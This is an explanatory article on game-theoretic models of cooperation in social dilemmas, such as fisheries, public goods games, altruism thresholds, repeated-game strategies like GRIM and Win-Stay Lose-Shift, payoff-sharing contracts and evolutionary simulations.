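# Altruistic incentives and the emergence of cooperation in social dilemmas with fixed and changing states

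## What are social dilemmas, altruistic incentives and changing states?

In a social dilemma, each agent gains by defecting, although all would be better off if all cooperated. A shared fishery is a standard example. Each boat earns more this season by landing more fish, whatever the other boats do. But if every boat does so, the stock shrinks and all of them earn less than if all had limited their catch. Cooperating here means limiting the catch, and defecting means overfishing.

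The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) reviewed 2,665 fish stocks in 2026 and classed 62.4% as sustainably fished and the rest as overfished, according to Mongabay's *Aquatic animal and terrestrial meat trades now almost on par* (2026). In the same review, the sustainable share was 89.3% in the Northeast Pacific but only 45.7% in the Mediterranean and Black Sea, according to the Marine Stewardship Council (MSC, 2026), which certifies fisheries. Manuel Barange, who directs FAO's fisheries division, named insufficient management as the biggest problem. These figures don't show why some crews limit their catch. The crews may fear a fine, expect to fish the same water for decades, or care what happens to their neighbours. Researchers who study social dilemmas try to distinguish such explanations, and in particular to establish when cooperation needs some form of altruism and when self-interest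 is enough.

### The standard games

The smallest model of the fishery has two boats and one season. Each captain decides whether to hold back (cooperate) or overfish (defect) without knowing the other's decision. The possible payoffs are R, the reward for mutual cooperation; T, the temptation to defect against a cooperator; S, the "sucker's payoff" for cooperating with a defector; and P, the punishment for mutual defection. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. The table shows the first boat's payoffs, using the prisoner's dilemma numbers from *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026). The numbers in brackets are the payoffs for the donation game, a simpler related game.

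| First boat | Second boat cooperates | Second boat defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | R = 3 (b − c) | S = 0 (−c) |
| Defects | T = 5 (b) | P = 1 (0) |

The first boat earns more by defecting, whether the second boat cooperates (5 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0). The same is true for the second boat, so both defect and earn 1 each, when they could have earned 3 each by cooperating.

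In the donation game, a cooperator pays a cost c to give the other player a benefit b, with b greater than c. For example, one captain might leave fish in the water that the other catches later, when they have grown. A defector saves exactly c whatever the other player does, which simplifies the algebra. The numbers 3, 0, 5 and 1 do not form a donation game, because defection there gains 2 against a cooperator and only 1 against a defector. With more players, a donation can reach several people at once. *Coopshift* (2026), a study of cooperation among language models, gives each of three players 2 points and lets each pay c to give b to each of the other two. With b and c both equal to 0.6, everyone ends with 2.6 if all donate and with 2.0 if nobody does, while a player who refuses when the other two donate gets 3.2. Donating can raise the group's total even when b does not exceed c, because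 two players receive b.

Some writers use "social dilemma" more broadly. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) requires that mutual cooperation beat mutual defection (R > P), lone cooperation (R > S) and taking turns at exploitation (2R > T + S). It also requires at least one of two motives to defect, greed (T > R) or fear (P > S). The prisoner's dilemma has both, while the stag hunt has only fear. In a stag hunt, two hunters together can take a stag worth 4 to each, but either can settle for a hare worth 3, so a hunter who trusts the other has a selfish reason to cooperate. A single round of the prisoner's dilemma offers no such reason, which makes it the harder test for any theory of cooperation.

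The public goods game extends the problem to a group. Each of n players receives some tokens and puts any number of them into a pool. The pool is multiplied by M and split equally among all n players, whether or not they contributed. A contributed token therefore returns M to the group but only M/n to its contributor, so the game is a dilemma when 1 < M < n. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) gives the traditional parameters, from experiments by Fehr and Gächter, as four players, 20 tokens each, and M = 1.6. Each contributed token returns 0.4 to its contributor. If all four players contribute everything, each finishes with 32 tokens, compared with 20 if nobody contributes. If three contribute everything and one contributes nothing, the free rider finishes with 44 tokens and the other three with 24 each.

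Fisheries belong to a second family, in which the selfish act is to take from a shared stock rather than to withhold from a shared pool. Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, argued that overexploitation at sea reflects the fact that marine resources, being common property, yield no economic rent. Hardin (1968) later gave the problem its usual name in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, using the example of herdsmen who share an open pasture. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds, a gain of nearly 1, but bears only a fraction of the overgrazing, a loss that Hardin set at 1 for the whole group. Every herdsman therefore keeps adding animals.

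With Hardin's round figures, the group would roughly break even on each extra animal, so a tragedy requires somewhat more damage. Suppose an extra animal, or an extra ton of fish, brings its owner a gain of 1 and causes a total loss of L, shared equally among n users. The owner gains if L/n is below 1, and the group loses if L is above 1, so there is a dilemma when 1 < L < n. This mirrors the condition for public goods. With ten boats and L = 3, the extra ton brings its captain a net gain of 0.7 and the fleet as a whole a net loss of 2. Commons and public goods differ in rivalry, as *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior* (2026) points out: a fish that one boat lands is no longer available to the others, whereas one person's benefit from a milder climate doesn't reduce anyone else's.

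### Best replies and repeated play

A best reply is the choice that earns a player the most, given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, in which every choice is a best reply to the rest, so nobody gains by changing alone. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the one-round prisoner's dilemma, but other games have several. In a lake game from *When Agents Lie* (2026), each of N fishermen catches between 0 and 5 fish, and if the total exceeds 3N, the lake collapses and everyone gets nothing. With four fishermen, the limit is 12. If each catches 3, anyone who takes a fourth fish collapses the lake and gets nothing, so restraint is an equilibrium even among entirely selfish players. Everyone catching 5 is also an equilibrium, because any three fishermen already take 15 and the fourth cannot save the lake alone. Garrido-Merchán stresses that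 an equilibrium is a consistency condition, which does not guarantee that players who start elsewhere will reach it.

Boats normally meet again next season, so they play a repeated game, in which players face the same choices and payoffs every round and can base their actions on what happened before. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight an agent gives to next round's payoff relative to this round's. The payoff in the round after next has weight γ², and so on, so a steady income of 3 per round is worth 3/(1 − γ) in total. One can read γ as patience or as the probability that there will be another round.

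Four strategies for repeated games recur throughout the literature. An Always Defect player defects in every round. A Tit-for-Tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. A Grim Trigger (GRIM) player cooperates until the other player defects, and then defects forever. A Win-Stay, Lose-Shift (WSLS) player cooperates if and only if both players made the same choice in the previous round, so the player repeats a move that earned R or T and switches after one that earned S or P.

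These strategies respond differently to a single mistake. Suppose two cooperating captains play the same strategy and one overfishes by accident. Under GRIM, the other captain defects forever, which ends cooperation. Under Tit-for-Tat, the captains take turns defecting, each copying the other's last move, until another accident breaks the pattern. Under WSLS, the mismatch makes both defect once, and since they have then made the same choice, both return to cooperation. But this forgiveness also lets Always Defect exploit a WSLS player every second round, when the player goes back to cooperating.

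GRIM also gives the simplest illustration of how patience can sustain cooperation. With the payoffs in the table, two GRIM players who cooperate earn 3/(1 − γ) each. A captain who defects gets 5 now and 1 in every later season, for a total of 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperating earns at least as much once γ reaches 1/2. At γ = 0.6, cooperating earns 7.5 and defecting earns 6.5, while at γ = 0.4, cooperating earns 5 and defecting earns about 5.7. Tit-for-Tat needs more patient players, with γ of at least 2/3, because it punishes each defection for only one round, so a less patient captain can do better by alternating between defection and cooperation.

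### How behaviour changes

In evolutionary models, players copy one another instead of calculating best replies, so strategies that earn more spread. Hilbe, Simsa and colleagues, in *Evolution of cooperation in stochastic games*, use a standard version in which every member of a population plays every other. A learner, with payoff π_L, and a role model, with payoff π_R, are then chosen at random, and the learner adopts the role model's strategy with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β(π_R − π_L))). Here β sets how strongly payoffs affect copying. At β = 0, the probability is 0.5 whatever the payoffs. At β = 1, it is 0.73 if the role model earns one unit more than the learner and 0.27 if it earns one unit less. Occasionally a member tries a random strategy instead, which introduces new behaviour. When a large, well-mixed population plays the one-round donation game, cooperators do badly because everyone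 receives about the same from others but only cooperators incur the cost c. Learners therefore tend to copy defectors.

A reinforcement learner instead changes through its own experience, becoming more likely to repeat actions that were rewarded. Under one simple rule that Garrido-Merchán describes, an agent that chose an action with probability p and received a reward u between 0 and 1 raises that probability by ηu(1 − p), where η is a small learning rate. With p = 0.5, u = 0.8 and η = 0.1, the probability rises to 0.54. Börgers and Sarin proved in 1997 that, as η shrinks, learners of this kind follow the replicator dynamics over any fixed period. The replicator dynamics are a model of evolution in which a strategy's share of a population grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average. More elaborate agents estimate the long-run reward of each action, often with a neural network.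 When several agents learn at once, each one's environment changes as the others learn, and the guarantees that hold for a single learner no longer apply.

### Two meanings of "altruistic incentive"

"Altruistic incentives" can refer to a preference or to an action, and the two are easy to confuse. In the first sense, an agent cares about what others get, so its utility is its own payoff plus α times the payoff of each other agent. At α = 0 the agent is selfish, and at α = 1 it counts everyone equally. A captain with α = 0.5 values a ton of fish in a neighbour's hold as much as half a ton in her own. Her altruism changes how she ranks the outcomes, but not the catches or the prices. The title of *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) uses "altruistic" in this sense.

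An incentive action, by contrast, is a reward or punishment that one agent gives another by giving up some of its own payoff. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2021) uses "altruistic incentive" in this sense, for rewarding or punishing others at one's own expense without any immediate gain. In its example, a punisher gives up 0.35 to impose a loss of 2 on a defector. Such an act changes the material payoffs that other agents face, but it doesn't imply anything about how the punisher feels towards them. A selfish captain may pay to have an overfisher fined if she expects to catch more fish next year as a result. A captain who cares about everyone has a reason to hesitate, because the fine hurts somebody whose payoff she values. With the numbers above, punishing immediately lowers her utility by 0.35 + 2α. Unlike preferences, incentive actions also raise the problem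 of second-order free riders, who cooperate but leave the rewarding and punishing to others. Evidence that cooperation depends on fines is therefore not evidence that it depends on concern for others, or vice versa.

### Games whose state changes

Every game so far has had the same payoffs each season, which describes fishing poorly. In *The Great Fish War*, Levhari and Mirman (1980) modelled a fishery in which both participants' catches change the fish population. The general framework for such cases is the stochastic game, or Markov game, which Hilbe and colleagues define by five parts. In the fishery, the players are the boats, and the states are the possible conditions of the stock, such as plentiful and depleted. The actions are the catches open to each boat in each state. A transition rule gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and what all the boats do. For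 example, heavy fishing might deplete a plentiful stock nine times in ten. A payoff function gives each boat's earnings for every combination of state and actions.

Without the depleted state, only one state remains, so the available actions never change and earnings depend on the catches alone. The boats then play the same game again and again, which is a repeated game. A repeated game is thus a stochastic game with one state, which is what "stateless" means. Players in a stateless game can still remember past rounds, and this memory can change what they do next but not the payoffs available to them. GRIM and Tit-for-Tat depend entirely on such memory. Garrido-Merchán notes that one can even treat the whole history of play as a state, although the number of such states then grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

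In a repeated game, a captain who overfishes today can suffer for it later only through the reactions of other captains. In a stochastic game, her choice can also affect her later through the fish stock, for better or worse, even if nobody reacts. She therefore has to consider this season's earnings plus γ times the value of the state that her choice helps to bring about, so one season's payoffs no longer determine whether defection benefits her.

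Changing states also make it less clear what counts as defection. Researchers often study learning agents in sequential social dilemmas, which are stochastic games. In these games, cooperation and defection are courses of behaviour, such as fishing lightly near the spawning grounds for months, and a single move need not be either one. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior* warns that designers cannot easily write rules for such an environment that guarantee a dilemma. According to Garrido-Merchán, the usual remedy is to train agents into different courses of behaviour, let them play against each other, and check whether the resulting table of payoffs has the structure of a dilemma.

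### The claim under test

In 2021, Dong and colleagues, computer scientists at Tsinghua University, expressed a widespread view when they wrote that game-theoretical studies of social dilemmas reveal that "altruistic incentives are critical to the emergence of cooperation". They added that the analyses behind this finding are limited to stateless games. By "altruistic incentives" they meant rewards and punishments, but people make much the same claim about concern for others.

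The GRIM calculation gives some reason to doubt that either is strictly necessary. Two captains with no concern for each other sustain restraint if they are patient enough. The retaliation they threaten is not an incentive action, because against a boat that always overfishes, a captain earns 1 by overfishing and 0 by holding back. But the calculation assumes two players who see each other's every move and have somehow both settled on GRIM. It leaves open whether self-interest is enough in single encounters, in large groups, or among agents who must find their strategies by copying or by trial and error.

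The remark about stateless games is truer of research on altruistic incentives than of game theory as a whole. Lloyd Shapley introduced stochastic games in 1953, and by 2018 Hilbe and colleagues had studied how cooperation evolves in them among players who neither cared about one another nor gave up any of their own payoff to punish others. Both parts of the claim therefore need examining: whether cooperation in fixed games depends on altruistic incentives, and whether the answer still holds when the players' choices change the game.

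## How much must a player care about others for cooperation to pay in a single encounter?

Two captains who will never meet again cannot reward or punish each other in later seasons. With the payoffs fixed, a selfish captain overfishes, and only concern for the other captain can change her choice. How much concern she needs depends on the payoffs.

In the donation game, the simplest case, a player who cooperates gives up c so that the other gains b. If she gives the other's payoff a weight of α, cooperating changes her utility by αb − c, whatever the other does. Cooperating therefore raises her utility when α > c/b. With b = 3 and c = 1, α must exceed 1/3, and at exactly 1/3 she is indifferent. If b were ten times c, an α just above 0.1 would be enough.

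### Concern and relatedness

Biologists use a rule of the same form, which W. D. Hamilton proposed in 1964. Under this rule, natural selection favours a cooperative behaviour if br > c, where b and c are the effects on the reproductive success of the recipient and the actor, and r is their relatedness (Allen, 2025, *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*). *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?* defines r as the probability that a cooperator meets a cooperator, minus the probability that a defector meets one, so r does not measure how anyone feels.

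Suppose b = 3 and c = 1, and cooperators meet other cooperators 60% of the time, while defectors meet them 20% of the time. Then r = 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. Cooperators earn 0.6 × 3 − 1 = 0.8 on average and defectors earn 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, so cooperation spreads even if nobody cares about anyone else. Captains with α = 0.4 who meet at random will also cooperate, even though r = 0, but this doesn't show whether selection would preserve them.

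Hamilton's rule also requires a single benefit and a single cost. Allen notes that real cooperation often involves several individuals whose contributions combine in complicated ways. Biologists can still fit b and c by linear regression, but they must already know whether the trait spread, so the fitted rule predicts nothing new. *The general version of Hamilton's rule* (Van Veelen, 2025) instead adds terms, each with its own benefit and measure of relatedness. The condition α > c/b has a similar weakness because it assumes cooperating costs the same whatever the other player does.

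### Greed and fear

In most prisoner's dilemmas that assumption fails, and a captain has two comparisons to make. If the other captain cooperates, cooperating gives her a utility of R + αR and defecting gives her T + αS. Cooperating is at least as good when

α ≥ (T − R)/(R − S).

This is the greed threshold: her gain from exploiting a cooperator, divided by the cooperator's loss. If the other captain defects, cooperating gives her S + αT and defecting gives her P + αP. Cooperating is then at least as good when

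α ≥ (P − S)/(T − P).

The fear threshold is what a player loses by cooperating with a defector, divided by what the defector gains. In the donation game, the fear and greed thresholds both equal c/b. In general, the greed threshold is lower exactly when T − R is smaller than P − S.

With the standard payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1 for R, S, T and P, the greed threshold is 2/3 and the fear threshold is 1/4. Two captains with α = 1/2 fall between them. Each would cooperate with a defector, for a utility of 2.5 instead of 1.5, but would exploit a cooperator, for 5 instead of 4.5. Moderate concern therefore ends mutual defection here without producing mutual cooperation. In equilibrium, one captain overfishes and the other cooperates, as in the game of chicken.

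There is also an equilibrium in which both captains choose at random. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026), which gives the same two thresholds, finds that in this equilibrium a player's probability of cooperating rises from 0 to 1 as the *other* player's altruism rises from the fear threshold to the greed threshold. It depends on the other player's altruism because each player's probabilities must leave the other indifferent between cooperating and defecting. If both have α = 1/2, each cooperates with probability 2/3, so both cooperate with probability only 4/9.

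If the payoffs are instead R = 4, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 2, the greed threshold falls to 1/4 and the fear threshold rises to 2/3, reversing their order. At α = 1/2, a captain gets 6 from cooperating with a cooperator and 5 from exploiting one, but against a defector she gets 2.5 from cooperating and 3 from defecting. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are therefore both equilibria, as in a stag hunt, and she cooperates if she thinks the other captain will do so with a probability above 1/3. The less she cares about the other captain, the higher this probability must be. At α = 0.3, it would have to exceed about 0.85.

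The captains need not care equally. In this game, a captain with α = 0.7 cooperates whatever the other does, and a partner with α = 0.3 who knows this will cooperate too. *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025) similarly divides stag hunt players into those with enough altruism, who always cooperate, and the rest, who cooperate with them but randomise when they meet each other.

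The payoffs for interactions between relatives in Ito and Tanimoto's *Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes* (2018) yield the same two thresholds, with relatedness, r, in place of α. As r rises, a prisoner's dilemma can become chicken, a stag hunt or a game with no dilemma.

Even a player who cares about the other's payoff as much as her own (α = 1) may not always cooperate. She maximises the total payoff, so she never exploits a cooperator if 2R > T + S, but she defects against a defector if 2P > S + T, because cooperating alone would then lower the total. The stag hunt with a stag worth 4 to each hunter and a hare worth 3 is an extreme case. Someone who waits for the stag alone loses 3 and gives the hare hunter nothing, so no value of α could justify it.

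These thresholds also assume that utility rises in proportion to payoff, so adding the same amount to every payoff doesn't change them, and the greed threshold in the standard game stays at 2/3. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* takes the logarithm of each payoff first, which turns the greed threshold into (log T − log R)/(log R − log S). Adding 1 to every payoff in the standard game then gives a threshold of 0.29, and adding 9 gives 0.54. On a logarithmic scale, exploitation harms a poor partner more than a rich one, so less concern for a poor partner is enough to prevent it. The altruism required therefore depends on how utility relates to payoff, as well as on the game.

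### Rival measures

Researchers measure concern for others on several scales, so the same game can appear to require more or less of it. The table converts between the main scales for n players, where α is the weight a player gives to each of the other players' payoffs.

| Measure | What each agent maximises | Conversion from α | Donation game, b = 3, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism, α | own + α × sum of others' | α | 1/3 |
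| Selfishness level, a | own + a × total | α/(1 − α) | 1/2 |
| Weighted average, δ | (1 − δ) × own + δ × sum of others' | α/(1 + α) | 1/4 |
| Common pot, β | (1 − β) × own + β × group average | nα/(1 + (n − 1)α) | 1/2 |
| Self-interest level, s* | s × own + (1 − s) × average of others' | 1/(1 + (n − 1)α) | 3/4 |

The conversions work because multiplying a utility by a positive constant doesn't change any choice. For instance, a player's own payoff plus a times the total equals (1 + a) times her own payoff plus a times the others'. Dividing by 1 + a leaves a weight of α = a/(1 + a) on the others' payoffs. We can check the numbers in the donation game, where cooperating changes a captain's own payoff by −1, the other's by 3 and the total by 2. Her utility changes by −1 + 1 = 0 at a = 1/2 and by −3/4 + 3/4 = 0 at s = 3/4.

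Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, introduced the selfishness level, the smallest a for which some outcome with the highest possible total payoff is a Nash equilibrium. They proved it equivalent to three other models of altruism. For a two-player dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives the highest total, the level is (T − R)/(2R − T − S), or 2 with the standard payoffs. Roesch, Leonardos and Du (2024), in *The Selfishness Level of Social Dilemmas*, give (T − R)/(2R − T), which is correct only when S = 0. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, S is −1, so their formula gives 1 instead of 1/2.

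The weighted average is common in psychology, where it is called social value orientation. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* applies it to learning agents but uses α for the weight on oneself, so a larger α means less altruism. In that notation, cooperation pays in the donation game only if α is below 3/4.

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) proposed the self-interest level, s*, which, unlike the other measures, is higher when cooperation needs less sharing. Their test is also stricter than Apt and Schäfer's, which requires only that the best outcome be an equilibrium. Willis and colleagues count a dilemma as resolved when cooperation is each player's best choice whatever the others do. The selfishness level therefore reflects only the greed threshold, while s* reflects the higher of the two thresholds.

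The tests agree in the donation game but can differ in other games. With R = 4, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 2, the selfishness level is 1/3, which corresponds to α = 1/4, while s* is 3/5, which corresponds to α = 2/3. Any stag hunt has a selfishness level of 0, because mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium among selfish players. Roesch and colleagues show the same gap, since raising a just far enough to remove greed from a prisoner's dilemma can leave a stag hunt. The stricter test, s*, is more informative for a single encounter because the players have had no chance to build trust.

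### Larger groups

For the public goods game, s* has a very simple form. Suppose each of n players keeps a share s of her payoff and divides the rest equally among the others. A player who contributes a token bears only s of its cost, since the others would have received the remainder. The token adds M/n to everyone's payoff. She keeps s of her own M/n and receives (1 − s)/(n − 1) of each other player's, which adds up to M/n again. Contributing therefore pays when

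s < M/n.

With four players and M = 1.6, cooperation requires each player to keep at most 40% of her payoff. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) adds diminishing returns to this game. Contributions up to some amount earn a multiplier of k₁, and any beyond it earn a lower one, k₂. Players contribute up to that amount when s is between k₂/n and k₁/n, and contribute everything only when s is below k₂/n. Simulated worlds have no such formula, so the researchers have to estimate s* by training agents.

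Large groups need more concern because the contributor's own return, M/n, shrinks as the group grows. Her net cost, 1 − M/n, approaches the whole token, while the total benefit to the others, M(n − 1)/n, can never exceed M. The required weight on each other player is

α > (n − M)/(M(n − 1)).

For M = 1.6, the concern a player needs for each other person is 0.5 with four players and 0.58 with ten. It approaches a limit of 1/M = 0.625 in very large groups, even though s* falls towards 0. Much of the fall in s* occurs because giving the same weight to each of nine people instead of three leaves a smaller share of the total weight for oneself.

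How the benefit changes as the group grows matters more than the size of the group. The next table compares the public goods game with two versions of the donation game in which b = 3 and c = 1.

| One player's cooperation | α, 4 players | α, 10 players | s*, 4 players | s*, 10 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gives b to each other player | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| divides b among the others | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
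| adds a token to the pool, M = 1.6 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.16 |

When a cooperator gives b to every other player, each new member increases the total benefit of her cooperation, so the required α, c/(b(n − 1)), falls as the group grows. Apt and Schäfer find the same trend in the selfishness level, which drops from 1/2 with two players to 1/26 with ten. They conclude that this dilemma becomes less acute in larger groups, while the public goods dilemma becomes more acute. A climate agreement that benefits every additional country in full may therefore need less concern per country than a fund that is split among a growing number of members.

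Apt and Schäfer's result for the commons looks much less favorable to cooperation, because the selfishness level is infinite. In their model, each player takes a fraction x of a resource and receives x(1 − X), where X is the total fraction that all players take. The group does best at X = 1/2. Suppose two players take 1/4 each, and one of them then takes 0.01 more. Her payoff rises by 0.0024, while the group's total falls by only 0.0001. The smaller the extra amount, the larger her gain relative to the group's loss, so no finite weight on the group's total can deter every small excess.

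The word "infinite" exaggerates the problem, though. An infinite a corresponds to α = 1, so players who value others' payoffs as much as their own reach the best outcome. Players with partial concern come close to it. Two selfish players take 2/3 of the resource between them and earn 0.222 in total. With α = 1/2 they take 4/7 and earn 0.245, out of a possible 0.25, which recovers about four-fifths of the payoff lost to selfishness. The selfishness level shows only whether the players reach the exact optimum, but for a real fishery, how far they fall short matters more.

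### Sharing payoffs by contract

In the work of Willis and colleagues, s* concerns a binding agreement between selfish players to hand over part of what they earn, not their feelings for each other. Two captains who each owe the other a quarter of their payoffs behave like captains with α = 1/3, because each has a material stake in the other's catch. Cooperation in a single encounter requires each player to bear enough of the consequences for others, and a contract can achieve that without altruism.

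A contract can also direct payments to particular people. Willis and colleagues describe these payments with a reward transfer matrix, whose entry in row i and column j is the share of player i's payoff that goes to player j. The diagonal entries are the shares that players keep, and every row adds up to 1. Willis and colleagues define the general self-interest level as the largest share that every player can be guaranteed to keep while cooperation remains best for all.

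They illustrate it with two games for three players, in both of which defecting gains a player 1. In the symmetrical game, a cooperator gives 3/2 to each of the other two. In the cyclical game, she gives 3 to the next player in a ring. If everyone has to share equally with everyone else, both games have s* = 3/5: a cooperator gives up 3/5 and gets back 1/5 of the 3 that she created. In the cyclical game, however, half of each player's transfers go to somebody whose choice doesn't affect her. The players do better with this matrix:

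| | To player 1 | To player 2 | To player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From player 1 | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| From player 2 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 |
| From player 3 | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

Each player now gives a share of her reward only to the player whose cooperation benefits her. A cooperator gives up 3/4 and gets back a quarter of 3, which is also 3/4, so each player can keep 3/4 of her reward, as in the two-player game. In the symmetrical game, each player depends equally on both of the others, so choosing whom to share with doesn't let anyone keep more than 3/5.

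The difference between equal and targeted sharing grows with the number of players. In a ring of ten, equal sharing would leave each player with 1/4 of her own payoff, whereas targeted sharing still leaves 3/4. Willis and colleagues also consider a circle in which everyone affects everyone, but the influence halves at each step. The share each player keeps then never falls below 3/7, however large the circle, and players need to share only with their two immediate neighbours. The same applies to preferences. A captain who affects only one neighbour needs to care about that neighbour, and caring about the rest of the fleet as well gives no further reason to cooperate.

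When the best outcome requires players to take different roles, neither concern for others nor equal sharing determines who takes which role. In a three-player game that Willis and colleagues call Too Many Cooks in Prison, the total payoff is 6 if all cooperate but 7 if exactly two do. Equal sharing can make each of the three arrangements with one defector an equilibrium, but it doesn't determine which player defects. If the players choose the defector in advance, an unequal sharing matrix can make that arrangement best for everyone, although each player then keeps only 3/11 of her own payoff.

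Such contracts require a common currency, some means of enforcement, and selfish players who are willing to sign. Selfish players have good reason to sign in the donation game if the contract takes effect only when both do, because it raises each player's payoff from 0 to 2. They have less reason to sign in chicken. In Willis and colleagues' version, a player earns 4 by defecting against a cooperator and 3 under mutual cooperation, so a player who expects the other to cooperate will refuse the contract.

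## Does repetition make altruism unnecessary, and can altruism get in the way?

A contract makes a selfish captain bear part of the harm she does to others. Repetition can have the same effect without a contract, because a captain who overfishes this season may face an overfishing neighbour in every later season. This threat can deter a captain who cares only about herself, if she is patient enough. How patient she must be depends on the game and on how the other player responds to a defection.

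### How patient selfish players must be

Suppose two selfish players in the donation game both use GRIM. As long as they cooperate, each earns b − c per round, for a total of (b − c)/(1 − γ). A player who defects gets b once and then nothing, because both defect from then on. Cooperating is at least as good when (b − c)/(1 − γ) ≥ b, which simplifies to

γ ≥ c/b.

With b = 3 and c = 1, γ must be at least 1/3. If γ is the probability of another round, the game needs to last only one and a half rounds on average.

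Cooperation in a single encounter required α > c/b, which is the same condition with α in place of γ. Someone who helps a Tit-for-Tat player loses c now and gets b back in the next round, which is worth γb to her. Someone who helps a stranger out of concern loses c and values the stranger's gain at αb. In the donation game, patience can therefore replace concern one for one. The rate differs in other games. With the standard payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, two players need either a γ of 1/2 or an α of 2/3.

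WSLS demands more patience, because it punishes a defection for only one round. The defector gets b, both players then defect and get 0, and after that both cooperate again. Had she cooperated, she would have earned b − c in each of those two rounds. Cooperation pays when (b − c)(1 + γ) ≥ b, or

γ ≥ c/(b − c).

Since γ is below 1, two WSLS players cannot sustain cooperation at all unless b is more than twice c. (The condition changes again if a defection also alters the state of the game.)

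| b/c | Lowest γ under GRIM | Lowest γ under WSLS |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.67 | none |
| 2 | 0.50 | none |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

A threat deters a selfish player only if she believes the other player would carry it out. Game theorists call an equilibrium subgame perfect if the players would carry out every threat in it. GRIM meets this test because once the other player is going to defect forever, a selfish player can do no better than defect too. WSLS also meets it when γ is high enough, because the round of mutual defection brings both players back to cooperation. Tit-for-Tat generally doesn't. If a Tit-for-Tat player retaliates against a single defection, the two players start taking turns defecting, whereas if she lets it pass, cooperation resumes at once. In the donation game, she prefers to let it pass whenever γ exceeds c/b, which is also when she has reason to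 cooperate at all.

### What the folk theorem leaves open

The GRIM condition is a special case of the folk theorem. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026) states the theorem as follows: any payoffs that leave both players better off than mutual defection can arise in equilibrium if the game goes on long enough. This covers full cooperation, but also arrangements that are much worse for one player. With b = 3 and c = 1, one captain could cooperate every season while the other cooperates only every second season. They would average 0.5 and 2.5 per season, respectively, and the exploited captain would still do better than under mutual defection. Constant mutual defection is also an equilibrium, however patient the players are. The theorem therefore shows that self-interest can sustain cooperation, but it doesn't show that selfish players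 will end up cooperating.

Cooperation between selfish players also needs an open-ended future. If both captains know which season is the last, both overfish in it because they have no future cooperation to protect. Restraint in the season before therefore earns no reward, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier season. The players must also be patient enough. In the donation game, no strategy can keep selfish players cooperating in every round if γ is below c/b, because even permanent defection, the worst possible punishment, is too weak a threat.

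Secrecy raises the patience required. Suppose a defection becomes known to both players with probability q, and otherwise has no consequences. GRIM then needs

γ ≥ c/(c + q(b − c)).

With b = 3 and c = 1, the threshold is 0.33 when every defection is detected, 0.5 when half are, and 0.83 when only one in ten is.

If everyone in a public goods game contributes until somebody fails to, the lowest patience γ at which contributing is worthwhile equals the lowest α needed in a single encounter. With M = 1.6, it stays below 0.625 however large the group is. But the group can only punish a free rider by ceasing to contribute altogether, and in a large group someone will soon fail to contribute by mistake. If each member makes a mistake in 1% of rounds, four players get through a round without one 96% of the time, but a hundred players do so only 37% of the time.

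Even with two players, mistakes can rule out cooperation that patience would otherwise support. *Who cooperates in repeated games* (Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand, 2014) analysed an experiment in which every round had a 7/8 chance of being followed by another. When b was 1.5 times c, GRIM needed a γ of only 0.67, so cooperation should have been easy to sustain. But the computer reversed each choice with probability 1/8, and a player who saw a defection could not tell whether the partner had intended it. Under those conditions, always defecting was the only equilibrium.

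### Whether selfish players find cooperation

Since so many outcomes can be equilibria, it matters how players arrive at one, and evolutionary models are one way to study this. Nowak simulated populations in which a strategy consists of four probabilities, one for cooperating after each possible outcome of the previous round. In each generation, every individual chooses a random partner for an endlessly repeated game, so each plays two games on average. Each individual then adopts a random new strategy with probability μ, and otherwise tends to copy those who earn more. Individuals don't care about others' payoffs and can't give up payoff to punish others.

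In populations of 100 with a mutation rate of 0.0001, payoffs stayed low in many prisoner's dilemmas, especially donation games. With 1,000 individuals and a mutation rate of 0.01, populations reached the highest possible payoff in every prisoner's dilemma that Nowak tried. In further donation games with populations of 1,000 and 10,000, cooperation remained high for costs up to 99.7% of the benefit. Earlier studies had mostly found that cooperation needed a low ratio of cost to benefit, but they typically used small populations and rare mutations.

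Large populations do better because they sustain cooperation for longer. Cooperation usually breaks down when reciprocators drift towards leniency. Suppose a reciprocator always answers cooperation with cooperation, but forgives a defection with probability x. With no discounting, a defector saves c but loses (1 − x)b in future help, so defection brings no gain as long as x is at most 1 − c/b. This limit is 5% when c/b is 0.95, and 0.3% when c/b is 0.997. While everyone cooperates, more forgiving individuals get almost the same payoff as stricter ones, so their numbers can grow until defectors can exploit them. In a large population, frequent mutation slows this drift by maintaining a variety of strategies. It also speeds recovery, because strategies like Tit-for-Tat must arise by mutation in a population of defectors. With 1,000 individuals and strong selection, populations spent nearly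 all their time cooperating when the mutation rate μ was between 0.005 and 0.05. Below 0.0001 they spent more time defecting than cooperating, and above 0.05 mutation overwhelmed selection.

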